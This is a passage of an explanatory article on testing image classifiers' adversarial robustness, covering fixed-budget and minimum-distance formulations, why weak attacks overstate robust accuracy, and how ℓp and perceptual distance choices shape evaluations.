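# Testing the robustness of image classifiers within a fixed perturbation budget

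## The problem being solved and the score it gives

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and someone who knows a network's inner workings can usually make it misclassify a photograph by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to such changes. Researchers usually measure it by limiting the size of the change, searching for the most damaging change to each test image within that limit, and counting the images that the classifier still gets right.

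### Images, logits and the attacker

An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, has 28 × 28 pixels with one value each, or 784 numbers. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Dividing the stored values by 255 puts them between 0 and 1, so an image with $n$ values is a point $x$ in $[0,1]^n$. The network computes one raw score per class from $x$, the logits $z_1(x),\dots,z_K(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Each test image has a true label $y$. A perturbation is the set of amounts an attacker adds to the values in $x$ to get the altered image $x'$.

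The tester plays a "white-box" attacker, who sees the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute how fast each logit changes as each pixel changes. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the opponent knows how the system works. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a classifier that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

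Searching for the worst input makes sense even without a real attacker. A system that fails on one input in a billion has a more than 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails. A deliberate search might find the failure.

### Two problems with one answer

Choose a distance $d$ between images, for instance the largest change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance) or the ordinary Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2). Choose also a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest distance the attacker may move. The allowed set is then

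$$B(x,\varepsilon)=\{x'\in[0,1]^n : d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\},$$

and the fixed-budget problem is to find the image in it with the highest loss:

$$\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} L(x',y).$$

The loss $L$ can be any number that grows as the classifier does worse. The easiest choice to interpret is the margin loss, $M(x')=\max_{i\neq y} z_i(x')-z_y(x')$, which is the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the true class. The classifier is right when $M(x')$ is negative and wrong when it is positive or zero, since a tie counts as wrong.

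The minimum-distance problem drops the budget and looks for the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong:

$$r(x)=\min_{x'\in[0,1]^n} d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(x')\ge 0.$$

Its answer $r(x)$ is the robustness radius of the image. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls the two problems the max-loss form and the min-radius form.

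Solving the fixed-budget problem shows whether the radius $r(x)$ is within the budget. Write $m(\varepsilon)$ for the highest margin loss in the allowed set. The set contains a misclassified image, and so $r(x)\le\varepsilon$, exactly when $m(\varepsilon)\ge 0$. Enlarging the budget only adds images, so $m$ never falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, and the radius is the smallest budget at which $m$ reaches zero. With an exact method for the fixed-budget problem, one could therefore find the radius by trying budgets and halving the interval each time. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) make the same connection in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They start from the question of whether some admissible image within distance $\alpha$ changes the model's behaviour by at least $\beta$. Minimising $\alpha$ gives the radius problem, and maximising $\beta$ gives the fixed-budget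 problem.

The equivalence is between exact answers. Approximate solvers for the two problems run different algorithms and can disagree about the same image.

### Where the formulations came from

Research on this problem predates deep learning's success with images. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. Security researchers call this evasion, and the term is still a keyword of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the draft taxonomy that the US standards agency NIST released in November.

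*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) gives an early fixed-budget statement of the problem for nonlinear classifiers. It defines $g(x)$ as the score a detector uses to classify a file as malicious, and the attack searches for the $x$ that minimizes $g(x)$ within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original file. The attack keeps lowering the score after the classification changes, because the defender can undo a bare crossing by shifting the threshold a little. In a demonstration on MNIST, the attack changed a handwritten 3 by at most 5,000 grey levels in total (on a scale of 255 per pixel) and made a linear classifier label it a 7, although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

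Later in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues extended the question to deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". Their version of the minimum-distance problem was to find the smallest ℓ2 change that makes the network classify an image as a chosen wrong class. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen class, adjusting the weight until the result just reached that class. Their comparison with random noise shows why the search matters. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations about a sixteenth of that size, found by optimisation, reduced accuracy to zero.

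Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, went back to a fixed budget, measured in ℓ∞, and proposed a one-step approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method: shift every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The form now in common use comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who put the fixed-budget problem inside the objective for training the network's parameters $\theta$:

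$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The attack is the inner maximisation, and adversarial training is the outer minimisation, which fits the network to the altered images. Liang and colleagues say the minimum-distance form came before the fixed-budget form. That is fair for deep networks, but the evasion paper used a fixed budget some months before Szegedy and colleagues wrote their paper.

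### Robust accuracy

Carlini and colleagues give two ways to sum up a classifier over many images: average the worst-case loss at a given budget, or take the mean or median of the minimum distances. Robust accuracy is what the worst-case average becomes when the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, subtracted from 1. For $N$ test images,

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : r(x_i)>\varepsilon\,\}.$$

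The formula also covers images that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. Such an image is its own nearest misclassified image, so its radius is 0 and it counts in the denominator but not in the numerator at any budget. At $\varepsilon=0$, the formula therefore gives ordinary accuracy.

Suppose five test images have radii of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Ordinary accuracy is 80%, because the classifier misclassifies only the image with radius 0. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.015 and 40% at a budget of 0.03. The images with radii 0.05 and 0.10 both count as robust at 0.03, even though the second takes a perturbation twice as large to misclassify, and robust accuracy at a single budget doesn't show that difference.

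### A failed attack proves nothing

For a real network nobody knows the radii. What a tester has is an attack, an algorithm that searches the allowed set for a misclassified image. If it returns one, anyone can check it: measure the distance, run the classifier, look at the answer. The image is not robust at that budget, and no later discovery will make it so. If the attack comes back empty-handed, either the allowed set holds no misclassified image or the attack missed it, and the result is the same in both cases. The tester counts the image as robust regardless. So, on any given set of test images,

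$$\text{measured robust accuracy}\ \ge\ \text{true robust accuracy}.$$

Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal" because it requires that no attack works, which no list of failed attacks can establish. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the average worst-case loss the adversarial risk. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus the risk that the attack measures. An attack gives a lower bound on adversarial risk and an upper bound on the robustness radius, and both amount to an upper bound on robustness.

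Weak attacks can make a defence look far more robust than it is. Uesato and colleagues re-tested several published defences with stronger attacks. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, fell from 75% to under 10%, and that of a denoising defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% to 0%. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group stayed close to its original 47%. Because weak attacks inflate some scores more than others, they can also put defences in the wrong order, as the original CIFAR-10 figures did by placing PixelDefend above the adversarially trained network.

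Published evaluations often overestimated robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. The scores were lower than reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) attacked 45 leading defences from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of them.

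In the 2013 evasion paper, neural networks looked much more robust than the rival classifiers at spotting malicious PDF files. Biggio and colleagues traced the difference to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, it was able to lower the scores of the same networks within the same budget.

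The inequality holds only if the returned image lies in the allowed set. If a bug lets a pixel reach 1.02, an error on that image is not evidence about the classifier's robustness. The inequality also applies only to the images tested, and a sample of 1,000 may by chance be easier or harder than the population it came from. When a tester runs several attacks, an image should count as robust only if none of them succeeds on it, so that adding an attack can never raise the score. Certification methods give a lower bound on the true value by proving that no adversarial example exists for an image, though they work mostly for networks designed with the proof in mind.

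### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

For a linear classifier no search is necessary. Take an image of three pixels and two classes, and let the sign of

$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b,\qquad w=(3,-1,2),\quad b=-1$$

decide between them. For $x=(0.5,0.5,0.5)$ the score is $1.5-0.5+1.0-1=1.0$, so the answer is the positive class. Suppose that it is correct.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. To reduce the score, the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, each by the full $\varepsilon$. The score falls by $3\varepsilon+1\varepsilon+2\varepsilon=6\varepsilon$, which is the largest possible drop because each pixel contributes its maximum.

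| ℓ∞ budget | Worst image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| 0.167 | (0.333, 0.667, 0.333) | 0 |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.7, 0.3) | −0.2 |

The label stays the same at a budget of 0.1 and changes at 0.2. The radius is 1/6, or about 0.167. All three pixels are in the middle of their range, so the limits at 0 and 1 don't restrict the attacker. If the second pixel had started at 1, the attacker could not have raised it, and the score would have dropped by only $5\varepsilon$.

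Under the ℓ2 distance, the smallest change that reaches the boundary moves the image in the direction opposite to $w$. A step of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $w$, which is $\sqrt{14}\approx 3.74$, so the radius is $1/3.74\approx 0.267$. The nearest image on the boundary is about (0.286, 0.571, 0.357). The same image and classifier have different radii under the two distances, so a radius is meaningful only if its distance is stated.

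This toy example also shows how an attack can fail. Suppose a tester draws random perturbations from the ℓ∞ allowed set at $\varepsilon=0.2$. The perturbations that flip the label fill a pyramid in one corner of the cube, with 1/288 of its volume. Even with only three pixels, fifty random draws all miss the pyramid with a probability of about 84%, and the tester then wrongly records the image as robust.

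Random search does far worse as the number of pixels grows. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that if the $n$ weights have average size $m$, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The effects of random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ mostly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, a random perturbation typically moves the score $\sqrt n$ times less than the worst one, or 28 times less for an MNIST image. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the exact formula to a logistic regression (a linear classifier) trained to tell 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon=0.25$.

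### Why deep networks allow no such formula

The linear calculation works because the weights are the same everywhere. Many deep networks are linear only within small regions of image space. Inside a region, each logit is a weighted sum of pixels, but at the border a unit switches on or off and the weights change. The allowed set generally doesn't fit inside one region, so the hand calculation doesn't carry over. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports experiments in which images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear along the fast-gradient-sign direction than along a random one.

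An exact solver would have to account for every region that the allowed set touches, and the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with each unit. Mixed-integer programming can solve the problem exactly for small networks of certain kinds. For anything larger, testers follow the gradient uphill to a local maximum, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry and colleagues found many such maxima, spread widely through the allowed set, with similar loss values. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that there may be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods do not find.

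The fast gradient sign method is a crude approximation that treats the network as if it were linear, yet it made an ordinary MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images at $\varepsilon=0.25$. But a robustness score needs a method that can come close to ruling out adversarial examples in a defended network, which is a much stronger requirement than finding them in an undefended one.

### Three sources of error

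A poor search is only one reason the final score can be misleading. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from the ideal measure, the share of images that have some misclassified look-alike, and makes one compromise at a time until it reaches a measure that can be computed.

| Share of images found to fail | Images considered | Quantity maximised | Search |
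|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | All that look the same to a person | Misclassification itself | Perfect |
| $R_2$ | The allowed set | Misclassification itself | Perfect |
| $R_3$ | The allowed set | A surrogate loss | Perfect |
| $R_4$ | The allowed set | A surrogate loss | A particular attack |

The error from the allowed set is $E_1=R_1-R_2$, the error from the surrogate loss is $E_2=R_2-R_3$, and the error from the search is $E_3=R_3-R_4$. True robust accuracy, as defined above, is $1-R_2$, and the measured score is $1-R_4$, so the score overstates robust accuracy by $E_2+E_3$. The allowed-set error $E_1$ is the gap between what the test is meant to measure and what people care about, and a better attack won't shrink it. It is guaranteed to be positive only if every image in the allowed set looks like the original, which depends on choosing the distance and the budget sensibly.

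The surrogate error is the least obvious, since it survives a perfect search. "Wrong" and "right" have no slope to climb, so attacks maximise something smooth instead, most often cross-entropy, the loss used in ordinary training: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. Xia and colleagues illustrate the trouble with a three-class linear model on two inputs, each between −1 and 1, with logits

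$$z_0=0.2a+0.8b,\quad z_1=0.9a+0.4b,\quad z_2=0.3a+0.9b.$$

Let the true class be 0 and the starting point be $(a,b)=(-0.7,\,0.4)$, where the logits are 0.18, −0.47 and 0.15 and the model classifies the point correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the highest cross-entropy in the allowed set is about 0.96, at the corner (−0.5, 0.2). The logits there are 0.06, −0.37 and 0.03, so class 0 still wins. At the corner (−0.5, 0.6), the logits are 0.38, −0.21 and 0.39, so class 2 wins, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.94. An attack that perfectly maximises cross-entropy therefore ends at the first corner and misses the error, and the point is wrongly reported as robust. This happens because cross-entropy can be highest when both wrong classes gain on the true class, whereas an error requires only one of them to overtake it.

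$E_3$ can be negative. For example, an inexact search that happened to stop at (−0.5, 0.6) would find a misclassified image that an exact search misses. The sum $E_2+E_3$ cannot be negative, because any misclassified image found inside the allowed set is a real failure. Maximising the margin loss exactly would remove the surrogate error, since the maximum of that loss reaches zero whenever a misclassified image exists.

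To measure how much each concession changes the score, Xia and colleagues tested five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with every combination of six allowed sets, 22 losses and five search methods, or 660 tests per image. They counted an image as robust only if it passed all of them. Scores of 0.617 to 0.630 under a standard PGD test fell to between 0.003 and 0.009. Most of that drop reflects a harder demand on the classifier, not measurement error in the usual sense. For the network trained by Mądry's method, adding four more search methods lowered the score from 0.623 to 0.619, and adding the other losses lowered it to 0.565, all within the original ℓ∞ set. Also allowing perturbations bounded in ℓ1, the sum of all pixel changes, lowered it to 0.035. So the original ℓ∞ score was too high by at least six percentage points, and the other 53 belong to $E_1$.

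The tiny contribution of the extra searches is also somewhat suspect. All four were transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on a different network and then apply them to the one being tested. These tend to be weaker than direct attacks. Xia and colleagues concede that their choice of optimisers may have been too narrow.

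## Choosing how to measure the distance

Nearly all tests measure the perturbation $\delta=x'-x$ with an ℓp norm,

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

usually with $p$ equal to 1 or 2, or with the limit $p=\infty$, where only the largest change counts. The ℓ0 distance is simply the number of values changed. (Strictly it isn't a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't double its ℓ0 size.) Each choice gives the attacker a different set of images to search.

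### What each norm allows

An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. An ℓ0 budget lets the attacker change only a few values, but by any amount. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets allow a trade between one large change and many small ones. Ten changes of 0.1 together have the same ℓ1 size as a single change of 1, but their ℓ2 size is only 0.32, compared with 1 for the single change. For an image of two pixels, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, the set of allowed perturbations is a square for ℓ∞, a disc for ℓ2, and a diamond with its corners on the axes for ℓ1. An ℓ0 budget of one value gives a cross.

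The three-pixel linear classifier from the previous section, with weights (3, −1, 2) and a score of 1 at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), shows how these shapes steer an attack:

| Distance | A nearest misclassified image | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.333, 0.667, 0.333) | 0.167 |
| ℓ2 | (0.286, 0.571, 0.357) | 0.267 |
| ℓ1 | (0.167, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.333 |
| ℓ0 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker lowers the score most by changing only the pixel with the largest weight. This lowers the score by 3 per unit of budget, compared with 3.74 under ℓ2 and 6 under ℓ∞, where the attacker can change every pixel by the full budget. A model that relies on many weak features is therefore especially vulnerable to ℓ∞ perturbations, which can push all of them the wrong way together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

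The choice of norm also affects how an attack on a deep network spreads its changes over an image. Liang and colleagues attacked 500 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and computed $\|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2$ for each perturbation. This ratio is 1 when a single value changes and $\sqrt n$ when all $n$ values change by the same amount. It was lowest for ℓ1 attacks, higher for ℓ2 and highest for ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ perturbation looks like faint grain over the whole picture. An ℓ2 perturbation also touches most values, but changes a minority of them much more than the rest. Perturbations under ℓ1 and ℓ0 tend to look like scattered specks. The loss and the solver also affected how the changes were spread.

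### Converting between norms

For any perturbation of $n$ values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_\infty,\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_1\le\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses these standard inequalities to carry results from one norm to another. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt n$ is about 55.4. Three budgets in common use for that dataset then work out as follows:

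| Budget | Spread evenly over all 3,072 values | As concentrated as possible |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 8/255 each: ℓ2 length 1.74, ℓ1 length 96 | One value by 8/255: ℓ2 length 0.031 |
| ℓ2 of 0.5 | About 2.3/255 each | One value by 0.5, or 127.5/255 |
| ℓ1 of 12 | About 1/255 each | 12 values by 1, from black to white or back |

The 1.74 in the table is the ℓ2 length of the longest perturbation allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the two budgets are not equivalent. The ℓ2 set of radius 1.74 contains the whole ℓ∞ set and many other perturbations, so robustness at 1.74 in ℓ2 guarantees robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞. The reverse guarantee is much weaker, because robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞ guarantees robustness in ℓ2 only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The two usual budgets overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, an attacker with the ℓ2 budget can change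 25 values by 0.1 each, which is over three times the change the ℓ∞ budget permits for any value.

The gap widens for larger images. A standard ImageNet input has $n$ = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and $\sqrt n$ ≈ 388, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows ℓ2 lengths up to 6.09. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) attacked an ordinarily trained network at this pair of budgets in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*.

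### Why ℓ∞ became the usual choice

Goodfellow and colleagues chose ℓ∞ in 2014 because digital sensors round their readings, which erases any change below a certain size. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes this choice as "reasonable but arbitrary", since people notice how many pixels have changed as well as the size of the largest change.

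Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gave a better argument for ℓ∞. A robustness test assumes that every image in the allowed set keeps the original's label, so a good distance should put a noisy copy of a digit closer to the original than a digit of another class. He searched MNIST for the closest pairs from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair in ℓ1 was a 7 and a 9, which were 19.9 apart in ℓ1 and 3.21 in ℓ2. Changing each of a digit's 784 values by 0.3 leaves it legible but moves it 235 in ℓ1 and 8.4 in ℓ2, so both distances put the 9 closer to the 7 than a noisy copy of the 7. In ℓ∞ the copy is closer, at 0.3 compared with 0.996 for the 9. Goodfellow conceded that uniform noise is an example that favors ℓ∞ and that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better on others.

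Convenience also influenced the choice of distance. After each step, an attack has to bring the altered image back into the allowed set. This is easy for ℓ∞ and manageable for ℓ2 and ℓ1, but most other distances have no formula for it. When Liang and colleagues wrote in 2023, the RobustBench leaderboard ranked defences only under ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

### Distance and perception

Budgets are usually kept small so that a person won't notice the change, or at least won't change their answer because of it. ℓp distances track this poorly, since people can notice a change that is small in ℓp distance and miss one that is large.

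Some images that look alike are far apart in ℓp distance. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting a picture by one pixel, which people hardly notice but which is a large perturbation in any ℓp norm for most images. In the extreme case of black and white stripes one pixel wide, a sideways shift of one pixel turns every black value white and every white value black. This is the largest distance possible, yet the picture still shows the same stripes. Real photographs are less extreme, but the distances can still be large. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two 32 × 32 photographs that a slight rotation and shift had turned into adversarial examples. The network took a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. At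 least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed in each photograph. The ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83 and the ℓ∞ distance at least 0.87, each around thirty times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. An ℓp test with the usual budget excludes such images, and networks hardened against ℓ∞ perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts, according to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019).

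Some images that are close together also look different. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to sort images into ten classes. One group saw the originals, another saw adversarial examples aimed only at the network, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well. For the ℓ0 study, a team member made the third set by hand in a photo editor, changing about 4.5% of the pixels in each digit. For the other two studies, the researchers set the attack algorithm to lower the structural similarity index (SSIM), an older measure that compares brightness, contrast and structure.

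| Distance from the original | Original | Aimed at the network | Aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are people's average accuracy. At the same ℓ2 distance, people scored 89% or 57% depending on where the image was changed, so distance alone doesn't determine how accurately people label an image. However, the ℓ2 budget was twelve times today's standard of 0.5, and the ℓ∞ budget was about three times today's standard of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might be impossible to fool at lower thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show that today's CIFAR-10 tests contain many images that people would mislabel. The next section covers how large a budget can be before labels change.

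Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to keep an altered image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers are on the streamer's side and don't mind. Spammers create their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

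### The case for keeping ℓp anyway

Defenders of ℓp tests mostly accept all this. Carlini and colleagues describe the ℓp attacker as highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but argue that a classifier which fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, likewise calls ℓp robustness "necessary but not sufficient". On this view an ℓp test is a minimum standard, so failing it is informative even though passing it proves little about security in the field. The exact definition also lets different laboratories run the same test.

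The argument is sound for an attacker who can set every pixel, since that attacker can always fall back on a tiny perturbation. It is weaker for someone who can only put stickers on a road sign, because a classifier could fail the ℓp test and still be safe from the stickers. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that the ℓp model assumes limits that real attackers don't face, and also assumes complete control of the input, which many of them don't have.

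Mangal and colleagues give two more reasons for using ℓp. First, testers can reuse ℓp methods for changes such as rotation by describing the change with a few parameters and putting an ℓp limit on those instead of on the pixels. Second, there is no formal definition of "looks the same" to replace ℓp. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might then fool both that network and the classifier at once.

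### Distances built from a network's features

Researchers have tried the second network all the same. The best-known version is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It passes both images through a network already trained to classify pictures and compares the internal activations:

$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y'^l_{hw})\big\|_2^2 .$$

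Here $\hat y^l_{hw}$ is the list of activations that the image $x$ produces in layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, rescaled to length 1, and $\hat y'^l_{hw}$ is the same for $x'$. The formula multiplies the difference in each channel by a weight from $w_l$, squares the results, averages over the $H_l\times W_l$ positions and adds up the layers. The designers fit the weights to human judgements, in which people see an image and two distorted versions and pick the version closer to the original. In a comparison reproduced by appliedAI, a German AI organisation, LPIPS matches people's choices better than SSIM or plain ℓ2 distance does.

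The set of images within a given LPIPS distance, though, has no simple shape, and there is no formula for moving an image outside the set back into it, so the usual attacks don't apply. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, who proposed training networks against perceptual attacks, wrote three solvers for this problem and set the budget at 0.5. Liang and colleagues compared these with their own solver, PWCF, a general-purpose method for optimisation under constraints. They attacked a perceptually trained network on all 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100. They measured distance with a close variant of the formula above, the Euclidean distance between the two images' full sets of activations.

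| Solver | Outside the set, cross-entropy | Success, cross-entropy | Outside the set, margin loss | Success, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 73.8% | 3.54% | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| LPA | 0% | 80.5% | 0% | 97.0% |
| PPGD | 5.44% | 25.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| PWCF | 0.62% | 93.6% | 0% | 100% |

PPGD repeatedly approximates the distance by a linear function and steps back towards the set of images within the budget. LPA adds a penalty for exceeding the budget, and Fast-LPA is a quicker variant. An attack succeeds if it produces an image that is within the budget and that the network gets wrong. A tester who used only PPGD with margin loss would have concluded that the network had 61.5% robust accuracy, when the true figure is zero. Almost three quarters of the final images from Fast-LPA with cross-entropy exceeded the budget, so they could not count as successes.

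The budget of 0.5 was also a poor choice. Liang and colleagues estimated the perceptual robustness radius of 85 images, and every estimate was far below 0.5. These estimates are upper bounds, so a competent attack at 0.5 ought to succeed on all 85 images, and such a test wouldn't help compare defences. A tester can look at a pixel change of 8/255 and judge how noticeable it is, but interpreting a distance of 0.5 between activations requires measuring some radii or showing the images to people.

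Some experimental evidence suggests that an attack can also distort a perceptual distance computed by a neural network. appliedAI attacked the VGG-16 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, then made "fake" adversarial images by adding the same perturbations to images they weren't made for. The fakes looked much like the real ones, but VGG-16 misclassified only 7% of them, against 99% of the real ones. LPIPS with VGG-16 features gave the real adversarial images distinctly higher distances than the fakes. With features from AlexNet, a different network, the gap shrank from 0.181 to 0.005, though it returned for a kind of attack that shifts brightness from place to place within the image. So a perceptual score partly reflects how the attack affects the scoring network, and appliedAI concludes that human surveys are still necessary. SSIM can also be misleading. Sharif and colleagues found a higher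 similarity score between pictures of two different animals (0.89) than between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it (0.77).

### What an ℓ1 budget rewards

ℓ1 attacks usually return sparse perturbations, and it is natural to suppose that they succeed because of the few large changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this by keeping the ℓ1 budget $B$ and adding a cap $c$ on the change to any one value:

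$$\|\delta\|_1\le B,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le c,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

With a cap of $c=1$, this is the ordinary ℓ1 set. With $B=4$ and $c=16/255$, the attacker has to change at least 64 values to spend the whole budget. Three established ℓ1 attacks were run on two ordinarily trained networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (18 combinations) to find the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success.

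A cap of 32/255 or lower was enough in all 18 combinations. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest single change fell by 80% and the effective number of changed values (the square of Liang and colleagues' ratio) nearly tripled. The drop in the largest change wasn't simply due to a smaller total change. When Shirian and colleagues reran one of the attacks without a cap but with the same total ℓ1 change, the typical largest change on a CIFAR-10 network was 0.306, compared with 0.063 with the cap. Both versions fooled the network on nearly all the images compared.

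An ℓ1 budget therefore allows sparse perturbations against ordinary networks but does not require them, probably in part because the budget was larger than most attacks needed. Uncapped success was above 86% everywhere except on a vision transformer, so most images had radii well inside the budget and the attacker could succeed even while using it inefficiently. In the linear example, concentrating the perturbation helps because it gets the most effect from each unit of ℓ1, which matters most when the budget is barely large enough.

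The perturbations that uncapped attacks find depend on their large changes. Trimming finished perturbations to a cap of 16/255 cut one attack's success to 3.8%, whereas searching under the cap from the start gave 91.9%. The uncapped baseline can also understate how many images are vulnerable. On the vision transformer, an attack succeeded on 63.5% of images with no cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some adversarial examples.

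Adversarially trained networks behaved less uniformly. On two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the APGD-ℓ1 attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tried, while the SLIDE attack kept its success at a cap of 64/255 on one network and 4/255 on the other. The APGD-ℓ1 result would be expected if ℓ∞ training had removed the weakness to small, widespread changes and left the weakness to large, local ones, but the SLIDE result suggests this explanation is at best partial.

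### Testing several distances at once

Under these conversions, robustness in one norm guarantees very little robustness in another, but a network may be more robust than guaranteed. The abstract of *Adversarial examples and where to find them* reports that training against ℓ∞ attacks is "surprisingly effective" at improving robustness in other ℓp norms, but Liang and colleagues say that such robustness doesn't generalise even between simple ℓp distances.

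The capped-ℓ1 study contains figures that go some way to reconciling them. With an ℓ1 budget of 4 and no cap, APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on the following shares of the CIFAR-10 images that each network had classified correctly:

| Network's training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet-18) | 96.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 28.5% |
| Against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together | 12.1% |
| Against ℓ1 attacks | 8.7% |

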